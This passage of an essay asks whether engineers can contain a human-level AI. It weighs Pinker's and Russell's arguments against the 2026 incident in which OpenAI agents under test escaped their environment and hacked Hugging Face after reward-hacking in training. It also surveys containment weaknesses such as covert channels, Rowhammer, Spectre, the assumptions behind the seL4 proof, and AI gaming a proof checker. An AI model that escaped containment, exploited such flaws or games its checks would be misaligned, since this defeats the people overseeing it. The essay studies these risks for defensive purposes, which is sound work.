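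Even testing a model's hacking ability requires giving it much of this. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while attempting ExploitGym, one such test.

A contained system may also have advantages that an outside engineer lacks. It is already behind the outermost defences, and its operators expect it to be active there. If its job is to write software that they later run elsewhere, its work leaves the container with their approval.

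### From some barriers to a particular one

The remaining premise is that a machine with the same ability, knowledge and access as a person could do what the person does. This is hard to deny if "ability" includes the skills the task requires. The difficult questions were whether a machine would have those skills and that access. Current models have the skills, and their access depends on their operators.

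The human contestants at Pwn2Own show that human ability can defeat some well-built barriers. This is enough to refute the limits assumption in its general form, which covers every human-level general AI. Someone could keep the assumption by taking "human-level" to mean the level of the median adult, but developers aren't trying to build that machine.

A general AI that is human-level only on average could still be superhuman at breaking into networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's results could therefore be relevant to human-level systems even if, as a defender might say, Astra is superhuman at this task.

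None of this shows that any particular barrier will fail. Firefox and Safari held in Berlin, Linux's remote defences held against Mythos Preview, and neither of the two OpenAI models solved any of Irregular's elite challenges in its published tests. An engineer's success against one product is weak evidence about another, especially one that is much smaller or has fewer connections. An operator can't use the equal-ability argument to determine whether their own barrier would hold.

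A barrier's record against past attackers can go out of date quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run on Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in every run it completed, so the earlier failures didn't show that the network was safe from AI. Before claiming that a system can't get past a barrier, a developer needs to test that system against that barrier, with at least the code, tools and time it will have in use.

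## Whether those who can build such a machine can restrain it

If a model gets through its barrier in testing, the developer can build a better barrier. According to the builders' argument, people clever enough to make a general AI will routinely do this before they let it do anything dangerous. The hacking results of 2026 don't refute this argument, because it doesn't depend on the machine being weak.

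### Pinker's case

In 2015, Pinker called it "bizarre" to think that roboticists wouldn't build in safeguards as they went along. He argued that they needed only the common sense that had gone into food processors, table saws, space heaters and cars. He also expected them to have plenty of time, because human-level AI was still 15 to 25 years away, "just as it always has been", and progress was slow enough for people to learn from each small step.

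In "Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas", a chapter of the 2019 book *Possible Minds*, Pinker points out that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95%, and often by 99%, since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Governments and engineers studied accident statistics and responded with regulations, safety devices and design changes. He thinks people who tell stories of AI disaster ignore this history. He also thinks the stories refute themselves, because they require people "so gifted" that they can design an all-powerful AI, "yet so idiotic" that they give it control of the universe without testing it.

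Pinker defended the same view against Russell in a debate that the Future of Life Institute published as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). He said car designers don't aim only at getting from A to B as fast as possible, because they also install brakes, a steering wheel and a catalytic converter. He quoted Russell's remark that nobody talks about "building bridges that don't fall down", since people just call it building bridges. Pinker thinks avoiding obvious disasters is likewise part of building an AI. He also said engineers should "test the living daylights" out of any system before giving it control over anything.

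This is a good argument. Accident deaths fell across many industries, though most of their engineers were not geniuses, and anyone who expects AI engineers to be an exception needs to explain why. Pinker was mostly criticizing stories about superhuman machines that run the whole planet's infrastructure, so his argument should be easier to make for a human-level AI on a locked-down computer.

### Whether skill at building carries over

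Engineers can build a machine by finding one design that works, but to restrain it they have to close every way past its restraints, including ways that haven't occurred to them. Bruce Schneier has long warned that anyone can design a security system that they can't break themselves. This applies to brilliant designers too, because they remove only the flaws they can see and have the same blind spots when they test their own work.

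Suppose a design starts with 20 flaws, and its designer has a 90% chance of catching each one. An attacker of equal skill but with different blind spots has a 90% chance of finding each flaw that is left. The attacker's chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.91^20, or about 85%. If the designer first hires an equally skilled outside reviewer whose blind spots differ from both of theirs, the attacker's chance drops to about 17%. A second such reviewer, with different blind spots from the other three, brings it below 2%.

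So the builders can afford a remedy. But the calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers' blind spots are independent. If one of the 20 flaws is a kind that no human reviewer thinks to look for, hiring more reviewers won't help, and a machine with unusual strengths might find it. The remedy also depends less on the builders' cleverness than on their willingness to pay for criticism and act on it.

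### Whether builders understand what they build

The manufacturer of a table saw chooses every part and knows what each is for, but developers of a language model choose only the network's general structure and a training procedure, which then adjusts billions of numbers to improve the network's output. The developers can inspect every one of these numbers and still be unable to tell from them what the model will do in a situation they haven't tried.

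Russell said in the debate that it was surprising that a huge network could be trained just by feeding it data. His example had a thousand layers of 20,000 units each, or 20 million units in all, and he said most people would not have expected anyone to be able to train it that way.

Pinker's chapter supports Russell on this point. He wrote that many of AI's successes came from faster chips and more data, not from a better understanding of how intelligence works. He meant this to counter the hype about AI, but it undermines his view that people gifted enough to build such a machine must know what they are doing. If faster chips and more data can produce a capable machine, people can build one without understanding it well enough to predict its behaviour.

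*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports what OpenAI found when it investigated its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment when the tools they were supposed to use weren't working, and some were rewarded for it. One agent, told to recreate a program, exploited a flaw to get at the original, copied the answer, and received credit for succeeding. OpenAI concluded that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the break-in.

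A barrier can work even if nobody understands what is behind it. A zoo can hold a tiger without a theory of the tiger's mind, because zookeepers know from long experience how high tigers jump and can build the wall accordingly. Developers don't have that experience with a new model, so they may learn what it can do only when it gets past their barriers.

### Random faults and searching opponents

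Ordinary safety engineering deals mainly with parts that wear out, people who make mistakes, and unlucky coincidences, rather than with machines that look for gaps in their safeguards. Engineers can estimate how often ordinary failures happen and add backups. If a lift has two brakes that each fail once in 10,000 uses, and the failures are independent, both fail together only once in 100 million uses. But an opponent that knows how to disable each brake can disable both without waiting for that coincidence.

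Rare faults also matter much more when something is searching for them. In the debate, Russell recalled that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of arithmetic problems without discovering a bug that made some answers wrong. Suppose such a fault affects one calculation in ten billion. A billion random tests have less than a 10% chance of revealing it. A user doing a thousand random calculations a day would hit it about once every 27,000 years, so the chip is fine for most purposes, but an attacker who knows which calculation triggers the fault can trigger it every time.

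Russell said that formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, would have caught the Pentium bug. He thinks an advanced AI is much harder to verify, because people care about its effects on the world, and nobody can fully specify those. He doesn't oppose testing, but he doubts it can provide much confidence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offered three comparisons in a reply that the economist Bryan Caplan published in 2016. He was answering Caplan, not Pinker, and writing about superhuman AI. He compared making such an AI safe to:

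- launching a rocket, which puts far more stress on its parts than a bridge has to bear, so that a bridge-builder's usual care isn't enough;
- sending a probe to Neptune, where the design has to work the first time, and engineers can send a repair only if the antenna still receives it;
- designing a cipher, because if something goes wrong, a powerful intelligence may be looking for loopholes in the safety measures.

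Not all of these comparisons apply equally well to a human-level AI. The rocket comparison relies on the extreme stress a superhuman mind would put on its restraints, and a human-level mind would exert less. The probe comparison matters only if a failure would put the system beyond its builders' reach, which is unlikely for a model that needs a large data centre and whose operators can shut it down. The cipher comparison applies best, because a human-level attacker can also search for loopholes. Yudkowsky adds that when designers block one kind of unwanted behaviour, the system may next come up with a very similar kind that they failed to block.

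The fall in accident deaths also depended on conditions that may not hold for AI. Engineers learned from accidents because the accidents were visible, society survived them, and the next one was usually much like the last. An AI system, unlike a saw, might hide the harm it has done, and failures that nobody notices aren't counted in the statistics.

Learning from accidents also takes time, and Pinker's expectation of slow progress has not held up well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued that developers must slow the improvement of AI so that efforts to prevent harm can keep up. If the length of tasks that models can manage doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a company that needs six months to learn from an accident and fix the cause will by then be guarding a model that can manage tasks about three times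 as long.

Even so, feedback has some value. Russell himself told Pinker that he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because people would probably get early warnings and respond to them.

### Whether naming a safeguard concedes the point

Russell's main reply to Pinker is that safety doesn't come about by itself. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell wrote that a culture of safety, when it works, consists of people pointing out how things could fail and finding ways to prevent it. Pinker cites that culture as a reason not to dwell on the risks of AI, but it depends on people dwelling on risks. Russell also noted that advanced societies with such a culture still had the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima.

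Pinker had already answered a version of this in an email that the blog Why Evolution Is True published in January 2019. He accused Russell of a "two-step" in which Russell imagines an outlandish technology without obvious safeguards and then points out that it must have them. "Well, yes; that's the point", Pinker wrote. He noted that even his food processor has a safety guard, and argued that nobody would build the machine without safeguards.

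Pinker is right that a danger becomes less likely once everyone has heard of it, and that a story about engineers who ignore an obvious hazard isn't a forecast. But someone who says that a machine needs a safeguard hasn't conceded that one exists. Pinker's food processor has a guard, and he can check that it works. In 2019 nobody had a comparable guard for a general AI, and Russell's point was that people still had to invent it.

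Russell also had a counterexample to the idea that clever people don't make such mistakes. He described an exchange with Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, who had said that people would have to be extremely stupid to put a wrong objective into a powerful system and use it worldwide. When Russell asked about Facebook's practice of choosing posts to maximise clicks, LeCun replied that the company had stopped doing that years ago because it was the wrong objective.

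By the end of the debate, Pinker conceded that he might have overestimated the common sense of the AI community. He still thought that worrying about exotic disasters did harm. He said fear after Chernobyl had held back nuclear power, although the accident killed fewer people than burning fossil fuels kills every day. This is a serious point about how much harm a failure does, but the barriers at Chernobyl still failed. People who rely on a barrier need to know how likely it is to fail, even if the harm turns out to be smaller than they feared.

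### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation got out of an environment the company had meant to isolate and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was among the world's most capable AI developers, and it was testing the models before release, as Pinker said engineers would.

Some experts blamed the barrier. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, quotes the Harvard researcher Stephen Casper, who said the system appeared "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored". Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, thought OpenAI probably should have completely isolated the test environment, though he acknowledged that he didn't know the details. If they are right, the second premise of the builders' argument still stands, because OpenAI's engineers could have built a barrier that held.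 But they didn't build one, which counts strongly against the third premise.

Others stressed that the models had only pursued the task they were given. The security expert Alan Woodward said that the agent hadn't gone rogue, because it was asked to do something and did it, basically by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, disagreed in part, because hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. OpenAI's view moved closer to his. It writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first treated the break-in mainly as a security issue, and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. This dispute matters for predicting what models will try, but the barrier should have held whatever they were trying to do.

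OpenAI had also deliberately loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking, so the incident, like the Zero Energy test, is weaker evidence about everyday use. But when engineers remove one layer of protection, they rely more heavily on the others. Saxe called the test "totally normal" and said the industry had been doing such tests for years. He thought the difference now was that the models had become powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems. Pinker treats testing as the step that keeps people safe, but here the harm happened during the test.

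The evidence best supports the view that leading engineers misjudged which restraints would hold. Sabin reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by the agents on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents access the internet without permission. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of the signals could have triggered an earlier response. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during tests before release, so the misjudgement wasn't limited to one company.

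This fits poorly with the part of Pinker's argument about feedback. OpenAI had small accidents and people who noticed them, but it didn't act on them for weeks. According to Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in first, without knowing which model was responsible, and OpenAI said the following week that it had traced the attack to its own agent.

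Pinker's defenders can fairly cite the response to the intrusion. Hugging Face detected it, partly with its own AI, and the damage it first disclosed was limited to several credentials and some internal datasets. OpenAI paused some of its work, delayed a model and added monitoring of an agent's whole sequence of actions. Other industries became safer in the same way. But OpenAI made these changes only after another company's systems were breached, and their argument was that builders would restrain the machine beforehand.

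### Could and will

People who have a good barrier may still not use it. OpenAI's engineers knew how to disconnect a computer, but disconnection makes many tests slower and some impossible. Whether engineers will restrain a machine depends on cost and competition as well as on whether they have the technology to do it.

A sensible company can restrain its machine too little. Suppose a stronger barrier costs $20 million, mostly in delay, and reduces the chance of a breach from 5% to 1%. A breach would do $1 billion of damage, of which the company would bear 30% and other people would bear the rest. The barrier prevents an expected $40 million of damage, so it is worth building for society as a whole. But only $12 million of that would fall on the company, so if it considers only its own losses, it won't build the barrier.

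Pinker has used this kind of reasoning himself. When Russell brought up the fossil fuel industry in their debate, Pinker explained its record by saying "no one has had to pay for the external damage they do". His figures on accident deaths also support it, because he credits regulations as well as engineers. Since those engineers worked under safety laws, the figures are weaker evidence for trusting engineers' common sense alone.

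Companies bear some of the damage from a breach. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI faced a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general as well as the delay to its model. If such consequences raised the company's share of the damage in the example from 30% to 60%, the barrier would save it $24 million and be worth building.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it, and that the right choices can make those risks very small. He calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", but thinks a company can counteract it by showing that careful practices are possible and pressing rivals to match them.

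Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that no specific incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic had made its stock market debut only 11 days before announcing it. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A defender of the builders' argument can therefore cite the delay as evidence that at least one company will slow down as a precaution, before anything goes wrong.

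It is less clear how much the delay helped. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, implies the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The forecasting model suggests that waiting before using each new AI model for AI research would do more. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. If it continued throughout the period of fastest progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months.

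These estimates measure how much later dangerous systems arrive, but Anthropic's stated purpose was to be better prepared for its next system. Six weeks of security work could help even if the rest of the field hardly slows down. Lifland disagrees more fundamentally about how much time the builders need. He thinks many years of slower progress are necessary to make the risk very small, and no company can give up years to its competitors.

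Amodei also wants laws that would block companies from training or using models above certain levels of ability unless their safety has improved to match. He can consistently want this while running a company that could restrain itself. In the example, suppose that $15 million of the barrier's $20 million cost is business lost to rivals who skip it. If a law made everyone build the barrier, the cost to each company would fall to $5 million, below the $12 million it saves. A company could then honestly ask the government to require a barrier that it wouldn't build alone.

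Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the AI industry police itself. He agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) mentions an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. They would have had little reason to sign it if they expected their employers to slow down voluntarily.

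## How reliable human computer security has been

Whether a company would pay for a good barrier matters only if people know how to build one. Computer scientists have been working on how to do so since at least 1973, when Butler Lampson, then at Xerox, described what he called the confinement problem.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who lets someone else's program work on private data. A modern example is a tax program that needs to see your income, but that you don't want to pass it on to the company that wrote the program. A program is confined if it can't send information to anyone except the customer using it.

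Some of the leaks Lampson lists are obvious. The program could save the data in a file that its owner can read, or store it until the owner next uses the program. Other leaks rely on things that nobody designed for sending messages. If the owner gets a copy of the customer's bill, for example, the program can hide information in the amount. A program can also switch between heavy and light use of the computer, and a second program running at the same time can detect the changes in speed. Lampson called this a covert channel because nobody intended it to carry information at all.

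Even a very faint covert channel can leak a secret. Lampson noted that a program can send a message reliably by affecting the computer's speed, however small the effect. Suppose it sends one signal a second and the receiver misreads 40% of them. By the standard formula from information theory, each signal carries at most about 0.029 bits, so a 128-bit encryption key takes at least 4,400 signals, or about 73 minutes.

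Lampson considered it quite impractical to stop the program from calling any other program, including the operating system, though this would be the simplest solution. He proposed that customers trust the operating system, confine everything else the program uses, and decide what goes into the remaining channels. For instance, a customer could calculate the bill from a published price list, which would leave no room for a hidden message. To disguise changes in speed, the operating system could slow the program down or access the disk unnecessarily. These measures might be expensive, so a customer who could tolerate some leakage might settle for limiting its rate. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

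In a 1975 reply, Steven Lipner concluded that closing covert channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably, whereas closing other kinds of channel reduced it little, according to lecture slides from Purdue University.

Containing an AI is easier than Lampson's problem in one respect. The tax program's owner is outside and knows what signal to look for, but a contained AI may have nobody waiting for its signals, in which case varying the computer's speed would communicate nothing. The AI's ordinary output is a worse problem than the bill, however, because Lampson's customer can work out the bill beforehand, whereas people ask an AI for answers they can't work out beforehand.

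Barriers meant to stop a program from reading or changing data without permission have failed many times, although Lampson had thought people already knew well enough how to build them.

### Four false assumptions

Virtual machines let several customers share one computer as if each had their own. In May 2015 security researchers disclosed VENOM, a flaw in the code that several popular virtual-machine products used to imitate a floppy disk drive. Hardly anyone wanted a virtual floppy drive by then, but the code was still there, and an attacker inside one virtual machine could potentially use the flaw to reach the underlying computer. The flaw dated from 2004, so for 11 years the products' makers had in effect assumed that a feature hardly anyone used was harmless.

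All software relies on memory to keep a value until something deliberately changes it. In 2014 researchers showed that reading one part of a memory chip very rapidly could alter values in neighbouring parts, an effect now called Rowhammer. They found it in 110 of 129 tested memory modules, and the oldest affected module dated from 2010. The following year, Google researchers used it to break out of a sandbox. The assumption had held well enough for decades, until manufacturers packed memory cells more tightly. A barrier could therefore stop working without any change to its software, and the public did not learn of the problem for about four years.

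Processors also save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting on it early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the work. Designers assumed that discarded work left nothing a program could use, but in January 2018 researchers announced two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that recovered secrets from the discarded work's effects on timing. Meltdown affected nearly every Intel processor made since 1995, so the assumption had stood for more than twenty years. Lampson had warned about this kind of leak, called a covert channel, 45 years before the attacks were announced.

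The most physical barrier is an air gap, which means keeping a computer off any outside network. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, crossed one, most likely on USB sticks that people carried in. The false assumption was that malware could reach a computer only through a network. This mistake was less excusable because viruses had already spread on floppy disks in the 1980s. A version of Stuxnet was circulating by 2007, but security researchers didn't identify the worm until 2010.

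These flaws survived for years in systems that experts used and studied, as did the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic found with Mythos Preview. A long period without a known failure is therefore weaker evidence of security than it seems, because it may mean only that nobody has yet questioned the faulty assumption.

Newer hardware is supposed to be harder to attack, but it has also failed. Witts (2026), in *Claude Mythos Helped Researchers Exploit Apple’s Flagship Security Feature*, reports that Apple spent five years building a defence against memory corruption into its chips, and that a small team with help from Claude Mythos got past it in under a week. In 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited hackers to attack experimental secure hardware. Synack's *How I hacked my way to the top* describes how one of them subverted designs from MIT and the University of Cambridge.

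### What vulnerability counts measure

The public list of known vulnerabilities, CVE, gained about 48,000 entries in 2025, or roughly 130 a day, up from about 40,000 in 2024. These counts are poor evidence that software security is terrible and getting worse, though it may be.

One problem is that a CVE entry can be almost anything. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, assign CVE numbers very freely because almost any kernel bug might matter for security. A mailing-list discussion in July had the title "432 Linux kernel CVEs" (Coopersmith, 2026). By contrast, Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, estimates from the same public list that Linux has about ten *critical* exploits a year.

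Counts of known flaws also rise when people search harder. Suppose one product has 110 flaws, of which researchers have found and fixed 100, while another has 50 flaws, of which they have found two. The first product has fifty times as many flaws on the public list, but only 10 left to find, while the second has 48. The list may also omit flaws that someone has found. Anthropic says that it or its partners have confirmed many bugs that they haven't yet reported to the software's maintainers, because they lack the capacity.

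Someone choosing a container for an AI needs to know how many exploitable flaws remain in it and how hard they are to find. The number of vulnerabilities reported each year doesn't show either. A determined attack on the actual system provides much better evidence, especially if the attackers know how the system works.

### The helicopter that hackers couldn't take over

The strongest evidence that people can build a good barrier comes from DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Its air team worked on a hobbyist's quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly itself. A red team of professional hackers first attacked both aircraft unmodified.

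Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the red team broke into the quadcopter easily and in several ways, and into the helicopter within an hour. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the red team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it wherever they liked. DARPA's *HACMS* adds that Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to cyber attack.

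The helicopter has a flight computer, which flies it, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs extras such as a camera. The mission computer's software was one large program on Linux, so a hacker who broke into any part of it could reach the rest, and then the flight computer.

Boeing's engineers rebuilt the software in stages. They moved the old software into a virtual machine on top of seL4, a very small, formally verified operating-system kernel. This did not improve security by itself, but it let them split the software into compartments that could exchange only certain messages. They then rewrote the most critical parts, including those that handled communication and encryption, in a programming language that rules out many common errors. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux. The engineers expected it to have flaws and designed everything else assuming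 that an attacker might control the camera software.

Much of the finished helicopter was still unverified. For example, its flight computer ran an unverified commercial operating system, which the engineers accepted because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

The red team then had six weeks to attack the rebuilt system, with access to its source code and design documents, and failed. DARPA next gave the red team a head start by letting them into the camera's compartment. They fully controlled the software there but couldn't get out or disrupt the flight systems.

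In February 2017 the helicopter faced cyberattacks while flying over Arizona. DARPA says two test pilots were aboard, while *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* mentions one safety pilot, who didn't touch the controls. In one attack, malicious camera software tried to change the helicopter's route. In another, a virus got in through an infected USB device, much as Stuxnet did. The attackers compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew on safely.

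In its final report, quoted by Cofer and colleagues, the red team called the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack to a degree rarely seen" even in hardened systems already in service. The team found no isolation failures in any of the formally verified components it assessed.

DARPA repeated the challenge in public in August 2021, when it brought the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that anyone could try to take it over and that nobody succeeded. Visitors could do whatever they wanted to the camera software. Safety rules kept the drone from flying, but this made little difference to a test of its software. The trial is weaker evidence than the helicopter trial, since people at a convention have much less time than a professional team with six weeks and all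 the documents.

HACMS's designers also didn't try to prevent radio jamming, and they treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, including one that would destroy the aircraft. Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) point out in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* that someone with access to the ground station could do harm with valid commands, such as opening a drone's parachute while it is climbing. They propose keeping seL4's compartments and adding a monitor that checks whether each command is safe at that moment.

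Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* gives the air team's budget as $18 million over four and a half years. Although the programme was expensive, it refutes the idea that a capable attacker with enough time can always break in.

### What the seL4 proof covers

The compartments held because of the seL4 kernel, which has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions in a mainstream operating system. Heiser, one of its creators, cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines. By that rule, a system of 30 million lines has 30,000 to 90,000 bugs, and even a kernel the size of seL4 would have 10 to 36. Small size alone doesn't make a kernel secure, and Heiser notes that several small commercial kernels have had critical vulnerabilities.

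The seL4 team removed such bugs from its kernel by proving that none of the kinds its proof covers were left. The central proof, finished on 29 July 2009, shows that the kernel's code does what its specification describes and nothing else. Researchers later proved that the specification has the security properties people want, chiefly that a program can't read or change data without permission. They also checked that the compiled version, which the computer runs, matches the code.

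These results hold for every program that might run on the kernel, however clever it is and whoever wrote it. If the proof's assumptions are true, even a superintelligent program in a properly configured compartment couldn't overwrite another compartment's data. The halting problem doesn't rule out such a guarantee, because the guarantee concerns only the container.

The assumptions are where such a program would have to look. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* lists the main ones for an earlier version of seL4:

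| What the verifiers assumed | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The processor and memory work as specified | An effect like Rowhammer changes data without the kernel's involvement |
| About 600 lines of low-level code are correct | The kernel makes a mistake when it deals directly with the hardware |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | The kernel starts in a state that the proof doesn't cover |
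| Devices with direct access to memory behave | A faulty or malicious device overwrites the kernel |
| Timing reveals nothing important | One program learns another's secrets from changes in speed |

Heiser adds that the proof covers only a kernel running on a single processor core, though work on several cores is in progress. If someone can make the hardware misbehave, he writes, "all bets are off". Coopersmith made the same point about Spectre and Meltdown, which bypassed formal proofs because real processors behaved differently from the verifiers' models.

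Timing is the hardest of these assumptions to remove. Sison (2026) explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that a kernel can prevent timing leaks only if it can divide up the processor's internal memory or clear it when switching between programs. The common processors tested lacked some of the instructions needed for this, so some leaks were impossible to close. The seL4 researchers and ETH Zürich have since built an experimental processor with the missing features, and a proof for hardware of that kind is under way. Lampson's covert channels are therefore still open on most computers.

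Sison also describes a gap in what the proof covers. Programmers learn what seL4 does from its reference manual, but nobody has yet proved that the formal specification matches everything the manual leads them to expect. A programmer could rely on a sentence in the manual that is slightly wrong, even though the kernel meets its specification.

Researchers also spent 11 person-years writing 200,000 lines of proof for about 8,500 lines of code. Heiser says the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as large would take about 1,100 person-years. Engineers can reduce the effort by dividing a system into small modules and verifying each one separately, but a large, tangled program is still impractical to verify with these methods.

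### Errors at the edges

In July 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) announced a fix for a critical bug that let a program with certain permissions crash the whole system. The bug affected every earlier version for one family of processors, including verified versions, because the verifiers had assumed in their proof that the operation involved was safe. The foundation notes that two standard toolkits for building on seL4 don't give programs the permissions needed to cause the crash.

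The same release fixed a flaw that could let an attacker who controlled a virtual machine and its supporting software run code inside the kernel. This is much worse than a crash, but the flaw affected only a configuration of seL4 that nobody had verified. A customer who knew only that seL4 was "formally verified" might not have realised that the proof didn't apply to their configuration.

Other verified software has a similar record. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor, and researchers have proved much of it correct. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* quotes a study that spent about six processor-years looking for cases where CompCert produced wrong code. By early 2011, CompCert was the only compiler in the study for which the testers couldn't find any such cases. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022)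 reviewed the bugs found in CompCert. None was in the verified parts, and most were in the unverified last stage, which prints the finished instructions.

Code can also be proved to meet a wrong specification. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) re-examined code that Amazon Web Services had verified and found mistakes in the specifications, some of them years old. A report of one mistake led Amazon to audit related code, where it found many similar problems.

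In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) found 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries described as formally verified. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in part of the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs. Cryspen, which develops one of the libraries, says in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that bugs have repeatedly appeared in unverified components while large verified ones stayed free of them. Kobeissi's last four cases are hard to reconcile with that claim unless a verified component doesn't include its specification. That distinction matters little to users, because code that matches a wrong specification is still wrong.

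Mistakes about which parts of a system to trust are especially hard to catch. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) observes that if designers draw the boundary between trusted and untrusted parts in the wrong place, a proof will confirm their mistake. It also warns that a team facing a deadline may weaken a specification until the proof succeeds, and that this looks like ordinary engineering judgement. However, writing a specification forces the team to state where the boundary is.

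### AI and formal proofs

By 2026 people were using AI both to attack verified software and to write the proofs. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes testing a file-compression program that ten AI agents had built and verified in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The proof guaranteed that decompressing a compressed file would return the original. kirancodes had a Claude agent attack the code, after removing the proofs and documentation so that the agent wouldn't give up in advance.

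In about 19 hours, the agent put the program through more than 105 million automated runs, far more than a person could carry out by hand. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs outside it. One was in the part that read archive files, which the original agents had never verified. The other was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs to run, and it affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point.

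AI may also make proofs much easier to produce. Kan and Kan (2026) conclude in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* that Claude Opus 4.7 can write proofs for advanced verified software fully automatically. If this works widely, the 11 person-years behind seL4 will no longer be a good guide to the effort required. People would still have to decide what to prove and check that their assumptions about the hardware were true.

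They would also depend more on the program that checks the proofs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used a bug in Lean, fixed in a newer version, to make a bogus proof of the theorem look correct. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* considers it very unlikely that someone would stumble on such a bug and believe a false theorem. That is reasonable for human researchers who want to know the truth, but an AI rewarded whenever the checker accepts its proof might find such a bug the way evolutionary search finds flaws in scoring. Running each proof through a second, independently written checker would make this much harder.

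Developers can also use AI to look for flaws in code that proofs don't cover. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, seL4 version 17.0.0 fixed problems in unverified versions of the kernel and followed an audit of the code outside the proofs. The foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting some of the issues, but didn't say in the announcement whether an AI found them.

### Stacking barriers

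Since most barriers have flaws, engineers often use several, as Babcock and colleagues recommend for an AGI. Suppose an AI is behind a sandbox, a virtual machine and a network filter, and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

But the barriers may have something in common, such as the same type of processor or an administrator who holds the passwords to all of them. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a problem that defeats every barrier at once, the chance that all three fail is slightly more than one in a thousand, about a thousand times higher than if the barriers failed independently.

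| Number of barriers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

In both columns, each barrier fails 1% of the time, so testing the barriers separately wouldn't reveal the difference. Testing them together might not reveal it either. An operator who ran 300 joint tests would have only about a 26% chance of encountering the shared cause, and would need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance.

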